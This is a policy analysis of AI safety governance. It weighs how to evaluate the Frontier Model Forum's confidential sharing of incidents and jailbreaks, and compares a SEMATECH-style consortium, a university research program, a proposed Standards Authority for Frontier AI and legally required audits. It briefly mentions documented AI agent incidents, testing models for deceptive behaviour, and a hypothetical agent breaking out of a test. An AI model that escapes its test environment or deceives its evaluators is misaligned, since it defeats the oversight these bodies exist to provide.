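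Companies can, however, contribute to public knowledge while keeping their names confidential. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by a non-profit that tests AI models, includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. It also includes 24 from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share may mean that its models misbehave more often or, more probably, that it reports such cases in more detail.

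Comparing dates would be the simplest way to test the Forum's defence. An independent reviewer with access to the channel's records could check when a developer discovered each incident, when it told the other members and when the public found out. If OpenAI had warned the others about the May incident in early June, they would have known about three months before the public. If it had waited until September, they would have learned nothing through the channel that they could not have read in the news. The reviewer could publish these intervals without describing the incidents.

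An early warning is useful only if the recipient acts on it. GAO interviewed companies to find out which SEMATECH results they had used. In a similar review of the Forum, reviewers would ask each member which safeguards it had changed, when, and which warning prompted each change.

An outside tester could directly measure the effect of sharing jailbreaks. Suppose it tries 100 jailbreaks that members have shared and 100 similar ones that they have not. Members' models resist 90 of the shared jailbreaks and 60 of the others, a difference of 30 percentage points. Some of that difference may be because the shared jailbreaks are easier to block. Non-members' models, whose developers have seen neither set, resist 50 of the shared jailbreaks and 45 of the others, a difference of 5 points. Subtracting this from the members' difference leaves 25 points that sharing could explain. If the members' difference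 were no larger than the non-members', the Forum would have to show that its sharing helps in some other way.

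## Which changes of design are on offer

Better records would show how much members use the Forum's work, but the Forum would still lack a laboratory, long-term research money and power over its members. Four designs could supply some of these things: a larger consortium like SEMATECH, a university program like SRC, an industry body that makes and enforces rules, and audits required by law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body of this kind, and Illinois already has an audit law.

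### A larger consortium

A consortium modeled on SEMATECH would set dues by revenue, borrow engineers from its members and take public money. Its main benefit would be a shared laboratory, which the Forum lacks. People from several companies could work there, trying the same test or safeguard on one another's finished models.

If each of the six members lent ten engineers at $500,000 a year each, the 60 engineers would cost $30 million a year, ten times the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025. The members could spare them. By the end of November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Computing would cost extra, but dues on roughly SEMATECH's scale would cover both.

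The Great American AI Act, a draft congressional bill from June 2026, would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The government paid SEMATECH about the same amount each year, although a dollar bought more then. If Congress gave some of the CAISI money to a consortium instead, it could attach the conditions it attached to SEMATECH's funding, including access for its auditors.

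SEMATECH's practice of borrowing engineers from its members is the hardest part to copy. Those engineers could talk freely about manufacturing equipment because every member wanted it to work better. An engineer on loan from an AI company might learn how a rival trains its models, so companies would probably restrict what their people could discuss, or send people who knew little. The consortium could also back the wrong project, as SEMATECH did with GCA. A well-run laboratory would give the industry better tests, but it couldn't ensure that anyone ran them.

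### University research over several years

A program like SRC's would deal with the Fund's main weaknesses, which are its one-year projects, the long gap between its rounds and the Forum's control over grants that might embarrass its members. It need not cost much more. Excluding computing and administration, 40 doctoral students at $100,000 a year each would cost $4 million a year, about what the Fund has averaged since its launch.

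The sponsors would mainly have to commit money for longer. An administrator that wants to fund every student through a five-year degree needs $500,000 per student, in hand or under contract, before the student starts. On those terms, the Fund's entire $12 million would have supported 24 students and left nothing for other costs. Regular calls for proposals would then require new money every year, as they do at SRC.

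Company mentors would need tighter rules than SRC's. They could explain how a model works and help a team get access to it, but would have no vote on grants and no say over publication. Mentors should also not take part in projects that test their own company's models. The administrator has to be financially secure as well as independent of the companies, since Meridian was independent and still closed. Sponsors could prepare for another closure by keeping the grant money in a separate account and naming a second organisation to take over.

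University research is slow. A student who began when the Fund launched in October 2023 would finish in about 2028, so the design would complement the Fund's short testing projects rather than replace them. It could also fail even if sponsors hired its graduates. SRC's sponsors were happy to hire graduates for any job, but a safety program needs its graduates to work on safety rather than on making models more capable.

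### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A company could pay for both kinds of research and still release a model that had failed every test. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, addressed this problem on 14 July 2026 by proposing an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the regulator of US brokerage firms. The body would test frontier models for deceptive behaviour and for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattack. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would also be able to slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

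Hassabis planned to begin with voluntary tests, for which developers would share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the United States would allow only models that passed them onto its market. According to The Straits Times, he expected the companies to provide most of the money, which he said would have to be substantial to pay for computing and attract very good technical staff. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. Amodei agreed with its aim but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

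The companies first sought a partnership with the government. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, and both accounts may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

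By late September the three had a working group and a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (the Authority). It would have four main functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

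This is less than Hassabis had proposed, as the table shows.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Backs the body and later makes its tests compulsory | No part in it |
| Board | Mostly independent experts | Not reported |
| Testing | The body tests models itself | Undecided |
| Models covered | All frontier models, open or closed, from any country | Meta and many open-source developers probably left out at first |
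| Penalty for failing | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |

CAISI already tests models, and some members of the working group thought it lacked the resources to keep up. They wanted additional tests but had not decided how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

The candidates would bring experience that the Forum's board lacks. Those considered for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group discussed three people for the top posts: Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June. The group had not approached everyone on its list, although 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports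 that it had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Well-known appointees would help the Authority's reputation, but its independence would depend more on who could dismiss them.

The Authority would also decide which models need testing, and critics see this power as the greatest danger. Three companies would help set the threshold that determines whether their competitors face tests. A high threshold could let Meta and other developers release dangerous models untested, while a low one could burden rivals that had no part in writing the rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says he thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere but that commercial interests also matter. The article also cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were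 only about four months behind the best closed American ones.

One person who had worked on Forum projects was sceptical for a different reason, suggesting that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up another organisation. This objection has some weight, because the Forum promised an advisory board and has not created one.

The Authority had apparently not started work by early December 2026. Some news aggregators described it in September as already launched, but The Information, which broke the story, said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. An Axios article of 2 December, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), recounts the autumn's calls for oversight without mentioning the Authority and says there was still no real enforcement.

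### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit that its members pay for, but its power comes from federal law, so AI companies could not copy that power without the government's help. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to allow associations of this kind, requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to one, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business, and it cannot escape by resigning.

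The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA closely. It approves FINRA's rules and can change them, hears appeals against FINRA's penalties, and can revoke its registration.

Two court cases show how much FINRA depends on this arrangement. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect a fine. Most firms pay anyway, because FINRA can shut out those that refuse. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision. If Congress gave the Authority powers like FINRA's, it would therefore also have to assign a public agency to supervise it.

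Without a law, the Authority would have only the powers that members gave it by contract, and none over developers that never joined. Members could agree to submit their models, pay fines and let the Authority publish their failures, and a court could enforce the agreement. But they could resign. Suppose a model fails a test, and the three months needed to fix it would cost its developer $2 billion in profit. If the largest fine is $100 million, the developer saves $1.9 billion by releasing the model and paying the fine. If it resigns before the test, it may avoid the fine as well.

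Insurers could strengthen the Authority's position by refusing to cover a developer that lacked its certificate, and large customers could do so by refusing to buy from one. American nuclear operators set up a private body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspectors have no legal power to close a plant, but their ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. The institute is a more encouraging precedent than FINRA for a body without statutory backing. However, a federal regulator that can close plants backs the institute, and nuclear operators do not compete for customers the way AI companies do.

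There is also a case for keeping the government at a distance, because it can intervene abruptly. About a month before Hassabis's proposal, the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. His worry is a good reason to protect a supervisor from political pressure, but not to go without one, because the public also needs some protection from the companies.

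### Audits required by law

A legislature can also require developers to hire auditors without creating a new industry body. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so the quality of the framework limits the value of the audit. A company that promises two weak tests before each release and runs both would pass, while a rival that promises five demanding tests and completes four would fail, although its models are probably safer. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less, as California's SB 53 may already have done.

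The Great American AI Act would go further. CAISI would license the auditors, who would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and, if not, recommend what it should do. Transformer read the draft as letting the company ignore the recommendations, but an aide to one of the bill's sponsors said the final version would make them binding. If it did, a private auditor could force a developer to change its plans, which neither the Forum nor a purely voluntary Authority could do.

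In exchange, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Supporters think a national system of auditors justifies this. Opponents point out that if the federal rules proved weak, no state could strengthen them during that time. AI companies also disagree. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write several state laws, including SB 315, into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

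California is preparing to do so. It has passed a law on independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems (SB 813) and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (AB 1405). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November a group of experts convened by the governor recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent checks during training as well as before release. State standards would remove the reward for writing a weak framework, but so far they are only a recommendation.

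The obvious precedent is the audit of public companies' accounts. Its main weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who wants to keep the contract. After Enron's auditor failed to stop the company's accounting fraud, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, under the SEC's supervision. AI auditors would have the same incentive to please their clients, with less agreement about what counts as a correct answer. A public agency could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a levy on developers.

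David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules and small ones cannot. A $5 million audit is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 does for its heaviest duties, but they then have to accept that some dangerous models may come from exempt companies.

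Amodei's own plans show why a law might achieve more than promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The company may want to start with a short trial, but a long wait also puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when every competitor has to wait too. Amodei argues that the public is endangered if even one company backs away from its voluntary commitments. Others think his plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

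No federal audit bill had become law by late November, as Tam notes in *United States*. That month's elections improved the prospects, but not enough to make a strong law likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably achievable and overriding a veto would be very hard. For the next two years, a sponsor who wants compulsory audits has better prospects in the states.

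### What the Forum would still do

None of the four designs would make the Forum redundant, though a larger consortium would come close.

| Design | Could it compel an unwilling developer? | Likely timing | Work left for the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger consortium | No | When members agree on dues | Little, since the Forum would probably become the consortium |
| University program | No | First doctorates about five years after the start | Telling researchers what companies need, and passing on results |
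| The Authority | Only members, and only while they stay | Planned for early 2027 | Confidential sharing and early drafts of standards |
| Audits required by law | Yes, within the law's reach | 2028 in Illinois | Advice on tests, and a channel for near misses |

The designs also work better together. An audit law needs people who can define a competent auditor and a sound test. The Authority could write those definitions, a consortium could try out the tests, and universities could train the auditors. The companies could then influence every stage, so a public agency would have to approve the Authority's definitions before an auditor relied on them.

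Companies should probably keep sharing information confidentially through the Forum, whichever design is chosen. If OpenAI discovers that one of its agents has broken out of a test, it has good reason to warn Anthropic the same day. It would hesitate if the organisation receiving the warning could also fine it. Companies would still have to report serious incidents to a regulator, but through a separate channel.

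### Why the founders want a second body

Three of the Forum's four founders are planning the Authority. The fourth, Microsoft, welcomed Hassabis's proposal but is not among the companies reported to be setting it up. One could take the plan as a sign that the Forum has fallen short. The Forum has a board, a staff, a legal agreement on sharing and three years' experience, and its first mandate includes support for standards. If it had turned the companies' promises into precise requirements, the Authority would have much less to do.

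However, the founders never gave the Forum power to make binding rules, and its structure would make them hard to add. All six members have a seat on the board, including Meta, whose chief executive opposed the government version of the plan. A board with a majority of independent experts would have required the companies to give up control of their own association. American brokers are regulated by FINRA and represented by a separate trade association, SIFMA. This evidence suggests the Forum was mostly built for a different job, and the plan for a second body is a criticism of it only where the two jobs overlap, in drafting standards.

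The Authority's first standards should show how well the Forum did that part. If they adopt the Forum's jailbreak scale, or quantify "significantly" in its biosafety threshold, the Forum's drafts will have saved the Authority months of negotiation. If the Authority starts over, its founders will have judged those drafts more harshly than any outside reviewer has.
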